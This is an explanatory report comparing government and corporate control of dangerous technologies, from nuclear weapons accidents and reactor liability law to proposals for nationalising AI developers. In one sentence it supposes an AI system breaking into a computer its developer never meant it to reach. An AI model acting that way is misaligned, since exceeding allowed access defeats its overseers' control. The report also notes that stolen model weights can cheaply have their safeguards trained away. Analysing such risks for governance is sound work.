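# Private and government control of dangerous technologies: the track record, from nuclear weapons to AI developers

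## What is compared and how a record is judged

Nuclear weapons, dangerous pathogens, hacking tools and the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems are among the few technologies with which one mistake or crime could kill a great many people or give a few people power over everyone else. Governments have kept some of these technologies under their own control, while companies have held others, sometimes under government inspection. Have such technologies been safer with government agencies or with companies?

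People now debate private versus government control mostly over AI, because companies build nearly all of it. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, likens AI to a weapon of mass destruction and wants it out of the hands of oligarchs. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, reached a similar conclusion on national security grounds. In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he argued that no startup could withstand the spying that very advanced AI would attract, and that "random CEOs (or random nonprofit boards)" should not have their finger on the nuclear button. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, in *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), replies that every major technological revolution produces the same call for central control. A commentator in The Business Times' *Who should own AI?*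 adds that bureaucracies favour caution over the hit-and-miss experiments that produce breakthroughs.

These writers disagree about facts as well as politics. The case for a government takeover is much weaker if agencies leak as badly as startups do, but the case against it is weaker if companies, left alone, have tended to cut corners. Both claims can be checked against the record of how organisations have behaved, though that record is patchy.

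### Operators, overseers and four arrangements

"Control" has several meanings in this debate. *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, in The Cairo Review, divides it into custody, release authority, access controls and the final right to decide. For most of this comparison, a cruder division between operator and overseer is enough. The operator is the agency or company that holds and runs the technology. The overseer is the board, regulator, legislature or court with power to inspect, correct or stop the operator. Critics often blame an operator for something its overseer should have caught, or the other way round, and a comparison that doesn't separate them will credit or condemn the wrong one.

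In a state-run arrangement, the agency that holds the technology also operates it. The US Air Force operates land-based nuclear missiles and bombers with its own crews, and its own inspector general grades those crews. The nearest overseer therefore belongs to the same service as the operator, although both answer to the president and Congress.

A contractor-run site is a facility that the government owns and a private company operates under contract. The American nuclear weapons laboratories and factories work this way. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, counts eight such sites under the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA). NNSA oversees the contractors, and its failures can be hard to separate from theirs. For example, NNSA requires contractors to supervise their subcontractors' cybersecurity, but FedScoop reported that three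 of seven contractors told GAO's auditors they did not believe this was part of their contract. If a subcontractor then loses a sensitive file, the failure is both private and public, because the contractor skipped a check and NNSA did not make sure that anyone did it.

Civilian nuclear power is the standard example of a private operator under a state regulator. Congress needed two attempts to set it up. The first, in 1946, created what historians at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) describe as a "virtual government monopoly" of atomic technology.

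The NRC historians date the end of that monopoly to 1954, when Congress let companies into the field. Congress also gave the Atomic Energy Commission two jobs, encouraging nuclear power and regulating its safety. During the 1960s a growing number of critics charged that the commission's rules on reactor safety, plant siting and radiation were too weak. In 1974 Congress abolished the commission and gave its safety work to the new NRC, as the NRC's *Our History* recounts. Congress thus replaced the regulator, while companies continued to run the power reactors.

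In the last arrangement, a private operator writes and enforces its own rules. AI developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, have come closest to it. For example, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets thresholds for dangerous abilities in fields such as hacking and biology, and OpenAI decides when a model has crossed one. A US executive order of June 2026 did not change that basic position. According to The Cairo Review, the order rejected licensing and created a voluntary 30-day process for the government to test models before release.

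Real cases move between these arrangements. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, points out that nationalisation usually starts with equity stakes, subsidies, dependence on government contracts and national-security vetoes rather than with a seizure. A company can stay legally private while the state gains more say over what it sells and to whom. The Pentagon and the AI developer Anthropic fought over roughly this issue in early 2026.

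Overseers, like operators, can be public or private. In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) compared who does the checking in nine auditing regimes in high-risk industries. Public bodies do more of it where failures would badly hurt outsiders, where the risks are uncertain, where the information is sensitive and where a company's claims are expensive to verify. In aviation, government takes a large part in designing the audit, gathering the evidence and judging it. For the security of radio devices, private auditors gather and judge the evidence, and the public body judges the auditors. Stein and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure how well any of the nine regimes worked, so their study is good evidence of where governments choose to look closely, but not of whether doing so prevented harm.

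### Inside a company, and inside an AI developer

Shareholders own a company and elect its board of directors. The board appoints and can dismiss the chief executive, who runs the company from day to day. But directors meet a few times a year, many have other jobs, and they depend heavily on what the chief executive's staff choose to show them. A chief executive can also control the board by holding most of the shareholder votes, as Mark Zuckerberg does at Meta through shares with extra voting rights. He can therefore replace the directors who are meant to supervise him.

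The board oversees the company from inside, while regulators and courts oversee it from outside. A board ordinarily owes its duties to the company and its shareholders, and the people a disaster would hurt usually have no seat on the board and no vote.

Training an AI model produces an enormous set of numbers, called the model weights, which determine how the model behaves. Anyone who copies the weights has the model. The owner still has it too, so a theft may leave nothing missing. The thief also doesn't have to accept the owner's restrictions, because anyone holding a model can cheaply remove its safeguards with some additional training, as Klyman and Piliero (2024) note in *AI and the A-bomb*.

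Internal deployment is the use of a model inside the company that built it, often before public release and sometimes without one. Governments regulate the equivalent stage in several other dangerous industries. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) reviews the American rules on biological agents and toxins, new chemicals and new pesticides, and finds that regulators have authority over what a developer does with a product before selling it. Someone testing a new aircraft or reactor also needs a permit, which limits what they may do. An AI rule that applied only at release would miss the period when only a few insiders can use the strongest model.

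### Four kinds of failure

An accident is harm that nobody intended. In March 1979 about half the reactor core melted at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, without a major release of dangerous radiation. An AI system breaking into a computer that its developer never meant it to access also counts as an accident, provided that no person wanted the break-in.

Theft or leak means the technology, or the knowledge needed to reproduce it, leaves the operator's control. The thief may be an outsider or an insider (a person with authorised access to the organisation's premises, systems or information).

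Misuse by staff is when insiders use their access to a technology for their own ends and against the operator's rules, without removing it from the organisation. For example, an analyst might use a surveillance tool to spy on a former partner. Employers try to prevent this with internal control, meaning the permissions, rules and checks that limit what an organisation's own people and systems can do.

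Misuse by those in charge is harder to stop, because they write the rules and grant the permissions. A head of government might order an intelligence agency to spy on the opposition, or a chief executive might have engineers build an AI model that secretly serves him. Internal control helps only if somebody can refuse the order without being punished, and otherwise an overseer has to stop the misuse.

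An organisation can do well on one of these and badly on another, which a single score for "safety" would hide. For example, restricting a secret to twenty trusted people makes theft less likely but leaves fewer witnesses if the person at the top misuses it.

### Why the records resist comparison

Secrecy hides state failures, and governments sometimes impose it just after those failures become embarrassing. For decades the public could learn whether an American nuclear unit had passed or failed its inspection. In 2013 and 2014, Associated Press reporters used those results as a starting point and documented security lapses, bad training and low morale in the Air Force's missile force. Defense Secretary Chuck Hagel then ordered two reviews, and the published one found deep-rooted problems. The secret one recommended restricting the inspection results, according to the AP's own account, which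 CBS News carried as *AP: U.S. nuclear inspection results now concealed*.

The Pentagon has classified the grades of nuclear inspections dated March 15, 2017 or later, including passing grades. The public learned of this only that June, from Pons's *Nuclear Inspection grade restricted in evaluation, decoration and award comments*, a notice telling Air Force staff to keep the grades out of performance reports and medal nominations. The official reason, that grades could reveal weaknesses to an enemy, is plausible. But Hans Kristensen, quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *USAF Upgrades Secrecy of Nuclear Weapons Inspections*, observed that decades of publication had brought no reported harm to national security. An absence of reported failures after 2017 could mean that the units improved or only that outsiders stopped seeing the results.

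Companies, by contrast, disclose selectively. Securities law requires listed companies to tell investors what matters to an investment, which differs from what matters to public safety. As Stein and colleagues stress, an outside auditor must get evidence from the firm it is examining. Private auditors also do poor work when they share the firm's conflicts of interest. Any count of published incidents partly measures candour, because a developer that reports a bad incident in detail looks worse than a rival that had the same incident and kept quiet.

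Governments had nuclear weapons first and kept control of them, while companies later got power reactors. Comparing the Air Force's record with warheads to a utility's record with reactors therefore mostly compares the two hazards rather than the two institutions. In AI, companies came first. Klyman and Piliero report that firms built 51 notable machine learning models in 2023 and governments built two, so there is hardly any state record to compare with the companies'.

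Older technologies can supply only some of the evidence missing for AI. *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), a commentary in AI Frontiers, argues that AI has no input as scarce and hard to get as plutonium or enriched uranium. Chips come closest, but smugglers move them. A good record of guarding plutonium is therefore partly due to the material itself, and is weaker evidence than it seems of how well the same guards would protect a computer file. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) groups AI with nuclear power, aviation and dangerous life-science research because the worst case in each is at least thousands of deaths in a short time. That is a fair reason to study how those industries report and investigate their failures, but not to apply their theft rates to AI. The older cases probably teach more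 about people (whether inspectors had real power, whether staff dared to report a fault) than about fences and locks.

Finally, the worst events are too rare for counts of them to show reliably which arrangement is safer. Suppose one arrangement carries a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe each year and another carries 2 per cent, with every year independent of the last. The chance of *n* years without a catastrophe is (1 − *p*)^*n*, where *p* is the yearly risk. Over eighty years, about the length of the nuclear age, the safer arrangement would have a clean record 45 per cent of the time and the other 20 per cent of the time. A clean eighty-year record is therefore only a little more than twice as likely under the safer arrangement. Shorter records are nearly useless, because even an unacceptable yearly risk of 26 per cent would produce ten clean years in a row about one time in twenty.

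### What a fair comparison would need

A comparison of private and government control would first need cases where both manage the same hazard. Nuclear power reactors come fairly close, because the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned corporation, runs them under the same regulator as privately owned utilities.

It would also need a known exposure, meaning how much opportunity for failure each operator had: reactor-years, laboratory hours, the number of people with access. Raw totals mislead badly without it. Take the 51 company models and two government models of 2023, and imagine 25 serious incidents among the first group and one among the second. The companies' total looks dreadful, yet the rate is about the same, roughly one incident for every two models. (With only two models on one side, even that rate would be close to meaningless.)

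The reports would also have to come from someone other than the operator, or at least follow rules the operator cannot get around. This matters most for near misses, which, unlike catastrophes, happen often enough to count. Nuclear power and aviation both have systems for reporting and investigating near misses, and *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) covers researchers who have studied those systems as models for AI. But a near miss is counted only if someone at the site reports it. A plant with many reports may be badly run, or its staff may be less afraid to file them than staff elsewhere.

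## What theory predicts for public and private control

The worst disasters are too rare for a count to show whether public or private control is safer, so writers on both sides argue partly from incentives. They ask what an operator loses when it harms other people, and who has the power to hold it accountable.

### What a company stands to lose

A company cannot lose more than it owns. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) calls a company judgment-proof if it could not pay in full what a court might order. He imagines an electric utility with $100 million in assets that is deciding whether to build a nuclear plant. An accident might cost other people billions, but the utility will treat it as a loss of $100 million. It may therefore build a plant it shouldn't, and spend too little on running it safely.

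Suppose a company with assets *y* spends *x* on care and has a chance *p*(*x*) of causing an accident with harm *L*. Society does best if the company picks the *x* that minimises *x* + *p*(*x*)*L*. But if *y* is smaller than *L*, a company that cares only about its average losses will minimise *x* + *p*(*x*)*y*. Another dollar of care benefits society as long as it lowers the chance of an accident by more than 1/*L*. The company stops sooner, once another dollar lowers that chance by less than 1/*y*, and it spends nothing if its assets are small enough.

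Suppose an AI developer owns $100bn and could cause a disaster that does $2tn of harm. For $2bn a year it could buy a precaution that cuts the yearly chance of the disaster from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent. The precaution would save society 0.5 per cent of $2tn, or $10bn a year on average, which is five times its cost. It would save the developer at most 0.5 per cent of $100bn, or $0.5bn a year, and less if the victims might lose in court, so a developer that cares only about money won't buy it.

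The example assumes that the developer must pay for harm however careful it was. Shavell found that the problem is milder under a negligence rule, where a careful company owes nothing. The precaution would then remove the developer's whole expected liability of $1bn (1 per cent of $100bn) instead of half of it. The developer would pay up to that amount for the precaution, which still isn't enough.

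Anthropic, which applied in October 2026 to sell shares to the public, held about $112.4bn in cash at the end of June, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. The article also relays press estimates that the company could be worth $1.5tn to $2tn. The cash makes the invented developer look realistic, but the valuation makes the example look too pessimistic. If owners expect a catastrophe to destroy a $1.5tn business, the precaution saves them an expected $7.5bn a year, so they would pay $2bn for it. The precaution would be worth buying as long as they had more than $400bn to lose.

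That is a weakness in the case against private control, though it only moves the limit on what owners can lose. Once a disaster is bad enough to destroy the company, its owners lose no more if it kills ten million people than if it kills ten thousand. A company whose share price has collapsed also has less to protect, and may take bigger risks. For smaller disasters, the ordinary law of damages may work fairly well. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) tests whether leading AI companies could pay about $20bn in damages, all or nearly all of which insurers could feasibly cover. Anthropic had enough cash to pay that more than five times over.

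Competition makes safeguards more expensive, because a developer that delays a release by three months to add one loses customers as well as paying for the work. The public also benefits less from the delay if a rival releases an equally dangerous model in the meantime. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, observes that a developer has room to pause for safety work only if no rival is close behind. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do.) Anthropic's filing fits this pattern, at least as the blogger thezvi reads it in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. He concludes that Anthropic will admit outside evaluators without waiting for its rivals but will slow down only if the whole industry does, and that it expects to lose to rivals if it fails to build AI that improves itself.

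Governments race each other too. A government that merged its domestic developers would end the race between them, but it might speed up its own race with other countries.

### Insurance and the Price-Anderson Act

Insurance could in principle solve the judgment-proof problem. If the law made the hypothetical developer insure itself for the full $2tn, a fair premium would be $20bn a year without the precaution and $10bn with it, so the developer would spend $2bn to save $10bn. Shavell adds that this works only if the insurer can see whether the company is taking care. If it can't, the premium is the same either way, and a fully insured company has no financial reason to take care.

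Few companies would buy such a policy unless they were forced to, because $19 of every $20 in premiums would cover losses that would otherwise fall on somebody else.

AI developers may not be able to buy enough insurance to cover a catastrophe. According to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, Anthropic warns that no single insurer, and perhaps not even the whole insurance industry, could cover a catastrophic AI incident. Companies going public commonly list every risk they can think of, so the warning alone is weak evidence. But OpenAI had reportedly secured only about $300 million of cover for new AI risks, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*, which relays the Financial Times. More cover may become available in time. National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question* compares AI with hacking, which insurers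 at first covered only by default, then began to exclude, and later insured through a separate market.

Congress faced a similar gap with nuclear power and passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) explains that reactor owners now take on all liability for nuclear damage to the public and must give up most of their legal defences after a severe release. Owners carry $500 million of private insurance for each site. If the damage exceeds that, they owe an equal share of the excess for every large commercial reactor, up to about $158 million per reactor plus a 5 per cent surcharge. With 95 reactors covered, the insurance and these payments total about $16.3 billion. Above that figure the owners owe nothing, and Congress decides whether to pay the victims more and how to fund it.

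No American accident has used up the first layer. Three Mile Island cost the insurers about $71m in claims and legal costs, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. The 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan caused more than $90bn of damage to the public, while the Congressional Research Service calculates that an American accident involving three reactors at one site would have a liability limit of $47.8bn.

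Critics call the cap a subsidy, and supporters answer that victims get their money faster and more reliably than through ordinary lawsuits. Both can be right, because compensating victims is separate from preventing accidents. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) points out that capping liability does not cap the harm. The Act may still help prevent accidents, because every owner can be billed for someone else's accident and so has a reason to worry about the worst-run plant in the country. Owners also have a strong incentive unrelated to the Act, since a meltdown would cost them their own reactor.

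At contractor-run sites, the Department of Energy can promise to pay all of a contractor's liability for a nuclear accident, up to $16.6bn. Taxpayers then bear the cost, so the threat of damages gives the contractor almost no reason to be careful. The law instead allows the department to fine contractors for breaking safety rules, although a nonprofit contractor never pays more than its management fee. Employees and directors who knowingly break the rules can also face criminal charges. A private contractor's financial reasons to be careful therefore depend heavily on how firmly the government oversees it.

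An AI version of Price-Anderson would soon run into problems. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) predicts disputes over what counts as an "AI incident". The pool would also have very few contributors. Ninety-five reactors can share a $15bn bill, but five AI developers splitting the hypothetical $2tn would owe $400bn each.

Shavell also considers whether lawmakers could bar companies with too few assets from a dangerous activity, make parent companies or shareholders pay, threaten executives with prison, or order companies to take the precaution. An order works regardless of a company's assets, but the regulator must know which precaution to order, and that is hard when a technology changes every few months.

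### Why an agency may be no safer

A government can raise taxes to pay its victims, so it is not judgment-proof in the way a company is. But the officials who made the mistake don't pay. When one federal body fines another, public money just moves between accounts. Victims may also get nothing, because they can sue the US government for damages only where Congress has consented. After a disaster, the head of an agency and a chief executive may both lose their jobs, but the chief executive also loses a lot of money on company shares.

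Officials have no shareholders to enrich by cutting corners, but they may still cut corners to meet a deadline or beat a foreign enemy.

An agency can also fight its overseer politically. A company that a regulator orders to stop can go to court or lobby, while an agency can tell the president, who may also be the regulator's boss, that the order endangers national defence. This difference is easy to exaggerate, because defence contractors have political allies too. Bostrom notes that they hire former officials and spread their factories across important political districts. Compliance records at public and private plants can test whether regulators really get less obedience from public bodies.

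Secrecy is a bigger difference. A company can hide its failures, but a government can also make it a crime to reveal them. An official order made the Air Force's inspection grades secret, and the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, was hidden far more thoroughly. Bostrom writes that only a handful of congressional leaders knew it existed, and that they learned very little about it. Harry Truman, then vice president, heard of it only after Franklin Roosevelt died. For most of the war, Congress as a body could not oversee the project.

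Finally, a government already has police, soldiers and spies. Bostrom worries that AGI could automate policing, propaganda, intelligence analysis and military force, and so make a coup easier. If a company operates the AI and the government oversees it, each can block the other, which he counts as a point in favour of private ownership. (A company's executives might attempt their own seizure of power, so the argument needs an overseer strong enough to stop them.)

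Theory alone suggests that companies are worse than governments at preventing accidents that would cost more than the company owns, and that governments are worse than companies at preventing misuse by the people in charge. Neither prediction includes the size of the difference.

### The published positions on nationalising AI

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists a review of past nationalisations among the research still needed. The best-known proposals were published without such a review, although each relies on some claim about the past.

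In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner expects the American government to be running an AGI project by 2027 or 2028, and he doubts that it will need to seize any company. The leading developers would merge more or less voluntarily, and their relationship with the Pentagon might resemble Boeing's or Lockheed Martin's. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) suggests a legal route, the Defense Production Act, which lets the president compel companies to accept defence contracts.

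He also argues that such a project would be better than the alternative, because America's courts, laws and military norms have restrained its government for centuries, while AI developers' special governance structures "collapsed the first time they were tested". He adds that private companies make parts for nuclear weapons but are never allowed to possess a finished one. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) argues more broadly that governments have taken authority over the national-security uses of every technology with both civilian and military uses that seriously changes state power.

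The broader claim, that governments usually get control, is not evidence that they handle it safely. The comparison of institutions is more relevant, but one of the restraints Aschenbrenner names is generals refusing illegal orders, which requires human generals. He warns that a chief executive could launch a coup without his employees' help once AI had replaced most of them, and AI could replace soldiers too. He also isn't sure that a government project would be competent, and he recalls that American officials ignored a British report on the feasibility of the bomb for months in 1941.

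*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) makes a milder proposal: the US and its allies should develop advanced AI in partnership with companies, partly because companies are less secure than states. That last claim can't be settled by theory, but it can at least be tested against records of theft and leaks.

Torenberg (2026) makes a more playful argument for state control of military uses in *AI's Oppenheimer Moment*, published by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. He imagines that a private company called McBombalds built the atomic bomb in 1945. Its chief, J. Robert Oppenheimer, will sell President Truman only bombs with a switch that disarms them over cities, while keeping unrestricted ones for himself. Torenberg wrote during the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over military use of its models, and he asks critics of the government to explain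 why anyone else deserves the final say.

His historical claim is that the American government used the bomb to end a war, and that nuclear weapons have not destroyed humanity in the eighty years since. He rightly concedes that this may not even count as success with nuclear weapons. Surviving for eighty years proves little about the yearly risk. Another problem with the analogy is that the Pentagon, unlike Truman, had other suppliers. Fortune (2026) reported in June that the department claimed to have moved at least two-thirds of its AI work off Anthropic's models. A company that refuses a sale has far less power over a government that can buy elsewhere, so Torenberg's case gets stronger only if one developer pulls well ahead of the others.

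Schneier and Sanders (2026) argue in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* that the government should take over the two companies if investors decide they can't make money. Research would move to something like the national laboratories, overseen by Congress, and the data centres would become regulated utilities, like water or electricity. Executives and investors would not get large payouts. The condition did not look close to being met in October, when Anthropic reported $16.3bn of revenue for the first half of 2026, up from about $1.2bn a year earlier.

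Their evidence is the long history of public research institutions that produced major advances in spaceflight, telecommunications and nuclear power. This history is reasonable evidence that governments can innovate, but it doesn't show how well those institutions guarded secrets or prevented accidents. The advances also weren't purely public achievements. Private companies and universities run many of the national laboratories under contract, and Bell Labs, which belonged to AT&T, did some of the most important work in telecommunications.

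In *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, an essay for Lawfare, Chessen and Martell (2025) oppose a Manhattan Project for AI but still want a big government programme, modelled on Apollo, the civilian programme that put people on the Moon. They object to secrecy and military control, which they think would concentrate power and encourage a race that China might win. They cite nuclear power as a warning. By their count it has killed only 11 people in the United States in seventy years, but it lost the public's trust because people associated it with bombs and feared radiation.

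If that account is right, a good safety record is not enough to earn trust, and the government's choice to begin with a secret weapon hurt the civilian industry for decades. But the argument is only about public acceptance. An open programme can still be dangerous, as Apollo was in 1967, when three astronauts died in a fire during a ground test.

Bostrom would keep AGI in companies but open their shares to investors worldwide, including rival governments. The host government would still regulate the companies and could halt unsafe work, but it would promise not to nationalise them. To make the promise credible, he suggests putting some data centres abroad, or even giving a group of foreign countries the joint power to switch off data centres in the US. He expects wide ownership to make the race less intense, since a country that holds shares in the winner has less reason to sabotage it.

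His proposal relies on property law because, he argues, courts and investors have long experience of protecting shareholders, while any institution designed specially for AGI would be untried. His main objection to an American national project is that it would shut out the 95.8 per cent of people who live elsewhere. He mentions the secrecy of the Manhattan Project only as a supporting reason to doubt that even Americans would control such a project. But property law has mostly protected owners, and most of the people an AI disaster would hurt are not owners. Wide shareholding might narrow that gap a little. An investor with savings spread across the whole economy would lose far more in a $2tn disaster than their shares in one company are worth, and so has a reason to vote for precautions that the company alone would skip.

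Scattering data centres across several countries makes them harder for Washington to seize, but it also makes them harder for Washington to inspect and gives thieves more targets.

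## Nuclear weapons in state custody and at contractor-run sites

The American government has held nuclear weapons for eighty years without an accidental or unauthorised nuclear explosion. No other country has had one either, as Rowan writes in *A Perfect Record* (2015). Supporters of state control over AI often cite this record, but it covers only the worst outcome. American bombs have burned, fallen out of aircraft and sunk in the sea, and in 2007 the Air Force lost track of six warheads for more than a day. Two physicists gave the design of the bomb to Soviet agents before the United States had tested one.

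### The Pentagon's list of accidents

A nuclear bomb contains ordinary high explosive packed around a core of plutonium or uranium. When all the explosive goes off at the same instant, it squeezes the core until a nuclear chain reaction starts. A crash or fire can also set off the explosive, killing people nearby and perhaps scattering plutonium, but the explosive will usually go off unevenly and cause no nuclear explosion.

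The Department of Defense's *Narrative Summaries of Accidents Involving U.S. Nuclear Weapons 1950-1980* lists 32 accidents. The department counted an event if a weapon burned or its explosive went off, if radioactive material escaped, if anyone stole, lost or jettisoned a weapon, or if the public was in danger. Twenty-seven of the 32 involved aircraft. In August 1950 a bomber crashed on take-off in California, and firefighters fought the blaze for 12 to 15 minutes before the bomb's explosive detonated. The crash and the blast killed 19 people. In December 1965 a jet carrying a nuclear weapon rolled off the elevator of an aircraft carrier into the Pacific, and the Navy lost the pilot, the aircraft and the bomb.

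Two of the accidents spread radioactive material widely. In 1966 a B-52 bomber collided with a tanker aircraft over Palomares, Spain, and American crews removed about 1,400 tons of soil and vegetation from the area. In 1968 another B-52 crashed near Thule, Greenland. Both bombers were on airborne alert, the Air Force's practice of keeping some armed bombers in the air so that a surprise attack could not destroy them all on the ground.

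The Air Force ended airborne alert in 1968, partly because of these two crashes and partly because missiles could now do the same job. All but one of the 32 accidents had happened by the end of that spring. The last happened in 1980 at Damascus, Arkansas, when a repairman dropped a wrench socket that punctured a missile's fuel tank. The explosion some hours later killed one man. Older aircraft were also leaving service, but such a steep drop in accidents suggests that safety depended heavily on how often crews flew with live bombs.

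The department believed its list was complete, though it acknowledged that an early accident might be missing. The journalist Eric Schlosser, who wrote *Command and Control*, thinks the figure of 32 is arbitrary. He says in Drollette's *Interview with Eric Schlosser* (2023) that 16 of the 32 could not have ended in a nuclear explosion, mostly because the bomb had no core, and that the list leaves out several accidents that were more dangerous.

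One of those happened in January 1961 at Lakenheath, an American air base in England. A fighter on alert dropped its fuel tanks when the pilot started the engines, and burning fuel engulfed the hydrogen bomb underneath. Firefighters put out the flames before the bomb's explosive went off. The American and British governments both denied that the accident had happened. The Pentagon's public list does include an almost identical fire at a Pacific base in 1959, which was less dangerous because the bomb's core was nowhere near the aircraft.

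Schlosser also obtained a much longer document, the Defense Atomic Support Agency's *Accidents and Incidents Involving Nuclear Weapons*, dated October 1967. By his count, it covers about 1,000 accidents and incidents in under ten years, though many were trivial. The agency compiled it for commanders and others responsible for nuclear weapons, but Bob Peurifoy and Bill Stevens, the leading safety engineers at Sandia, had never seen it until Schlosser showed it to them.

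Sandia is the contractor-run laboratory that designs the electrical parts of American nuclear weapons. For a safety study in 1959, Sandia physicist Carl Carlson had to extract accident data from reluctant armed services, according to the National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014). He asked the Pentagon to send reports of every accident to the Atomic Energy Commission, which then oversaw the laboratories. The state operated the weapons and was keeping its mistakes from the contractor's engineers, who could have changed the designs to prevent them.

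### Goldsboro, 1961

The best-known close call came a few days after Lakenheath, on 24 January 1961, when the right wing of a B-52 on airborne alert failed over Goldsboro, North Carolina. The aircraft broke up, and two hydrogen bombs with yields of about four megatons each fell out. Three of the eight crew died.

A crew member normally had to pull a pin before the bomb's generator could supply power. The pin was designed to slide out sideways so that a fall alone would not remove it, but a cord connected it to the cockpit, and the twisting fuselage pulled the pin out of one bomb. *The final switch* (Wellerstein, 2013) quotes a Sandia review of what happened next. The falling bomb pulled a cable free, which started the generator. Switches sensitive to air pressure closed, the parachute opened, a timer ran and the batteries came on. When the bomb hit the ground, a crush switch sent the signal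 to fire.

The only safety device left was the ready-safe switch, which the crew controlled from the cockpit. It was still set to "safe", so the bomb did not explode. The switch worked as designed, but Sandia's engineers knew of some thirty cases in which switches of this kind had operated by accident.

Wellerstein explains that the bomb's own firing circuit would have set off the explosive in the normal way. People who doubt that the bomb came close often argue that an accident can't set off all of the explosive at once, which is a good argument about fires but doesn't apply here.

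The second bomb fell without a parachute, so its timer never started the high-voltage battery. The impact turned its arming switch to "armed", but also broke the switch's contacts. The National Security Archive at first judged that this bomb had come closer to a nuclear explosion than the first, but later corrected itself. The Pentagon's list records no explosion at Goldsboro, while Sandia's 1987 review reports that the second bomb's high explosive detonated on impact. The Air Force never recovered one part containing uranium, and bought the right to stop anyone digging there.

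Sandia's investigators worried about the cords that had pulled out the pins. A programme to remove the cords was already under way, and the investigators urged the Air Force to finish it quickly on the bombs it was flying on alert.

### Sound design or luck?

Were these near-disasters evidence of good engineering, because no bomb produced a nuclear explosion, or of good luck?

For the first decade, engineering was the main reason accidents did not cause nuclear explosions. Crews usually kept the core apart from the rest of the bomb, so a nuclear explosion was physically impossible in many of the early accidents. In the late 1950s, the military introduced bombs with the core sealed inside so that they would be ready for immediate use, but this meant that a crash now involved a complete weapon.

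The Joint Chiefs of Staff called the risk of accidental detonation a "negligible factor" because four separate control mechanisms had to operate before a bomb could go off. Nobody has published a reliable figure for how often the switches operate by mistake, but if the chance were one in a thousand for each mechanism, and the four were independent, the chance of all four doing so would be one in a trillion. At Goldsboro, however, a single crash tripped three of the four. After a crash like that, the chance of all four operating would be that of the fourth alone, one in a thousand on the same assumed figure.

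In *Limits of safety*, the political scientist Scott Sagan argues that adding backup devices to a complex system often creates hidden ways for several to fail together. He also argues that in organisations that run such systems, one failure quickly causes others, and people with their own interests to protect learn less than they should from near-accidents. His last point fits the case of the Sandia engineers who never saw the military's accident reports fairly well.

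The number of accidents is too small to prove that the designs were safe. At most sixteen of the accidents on the Pentagon's list could have ended in a nuclear explosion. Even if the risk had been 17 per cent in each, there would have been about a one in twenty chance that none of the sixteen ended in a nuclear explosion. Nobody thinks the average risk was that high, but that judgment is based on engineering analysis rather than on the absence of nuclear explosions.

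That analysis was weaker than the public assurances implied. In the late 1960s officials set a target of no more than a one-in-a-million yearly risk of an accidental detonation for an arsenal of ten thousand or more weapons. By the mid-1970s Sandia's experts had found that they couldn't predict when some accidents would cause a nuclear explosion or calculate how unsafe a given weapon was. They named four types of weapon that needed urgent attention, including the B28, the type that had burned at Lakenheath. Experts in these years also worried that one bomb's accidental detonation could set off others nearby, which they called "popcorn".

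Senior officials decided that, since no weapon had detonated accidentally, they could order more studies and wait for better weapons. This was poor reasoning because luck would have produced the same record. The Pentagon accepted the engineers' recommendations in principle in 1979, but Sandia's 1987 review still listed the same four weapons as a concern. The officials overseeing the arsenal failed more clearly here than the crews handling it did.

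Later weapons are safer. Designers now shield the detonators behind switches that should open only in response to a complicated signal, and include parts that fail early in a fire, disabling the bomb. Weaver's *One in a Million Given the Accident* describes how laboratories test and model such protections. Schlosser thinks today's weapons are far safer, and credits engineers and military discipline as well as luck. It seems likely that design protected the public in the early 1950s and does so again now, but that luck mattered a good deal in the years between, when crews flew complete bombs on alert.

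### The flight from Minot, 2007

A military can lose track of its nuclear weapons however well they are designed. On 30 August 2007, a B-52 flew more than 1,400 miles from Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota to Barksdale Air Force Base in Louisiana. Nobody on board knew that six cruise missiles under one wing carried nuclear warheads.

The Air Force was moving missiles without their warheads between the two bases, twelve to a flight, with six on a rack under each wing. The Defense Science Board's *Report on the Unauthorized Movement of Nuclear Weapons* (2008) traces the mistake to a change of plan. Staff at Minot decided to send a different rack because some of its parts would expire sooner. They changed the movement plan but not the worksheets that crews used each day, so the crews followed the old list and collected a rack whose missiles still had their warheads.

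The crew who opened the storage building should have noticed, because their first task was to check every missile. The crew who towed the missiles, the aircraft's crew chief and the aircrew were then each supposed to check them too, and none did so properly.

The four lapses reflected established habits and weakened procedures. To save time, the towing crew routinely hitched up the trailer during the first check, which should have taken about 45 minutes. Some staff didn't think that "verify" required a visual check. Minot had once marked racks of harmless missiles with placards and orange cones, but by 2007 it used a sheet of paper. The Air Force had also stopped requiring a signed handover by serial number for bomber weapons, although it still required one for the warheads of land-based missiles.

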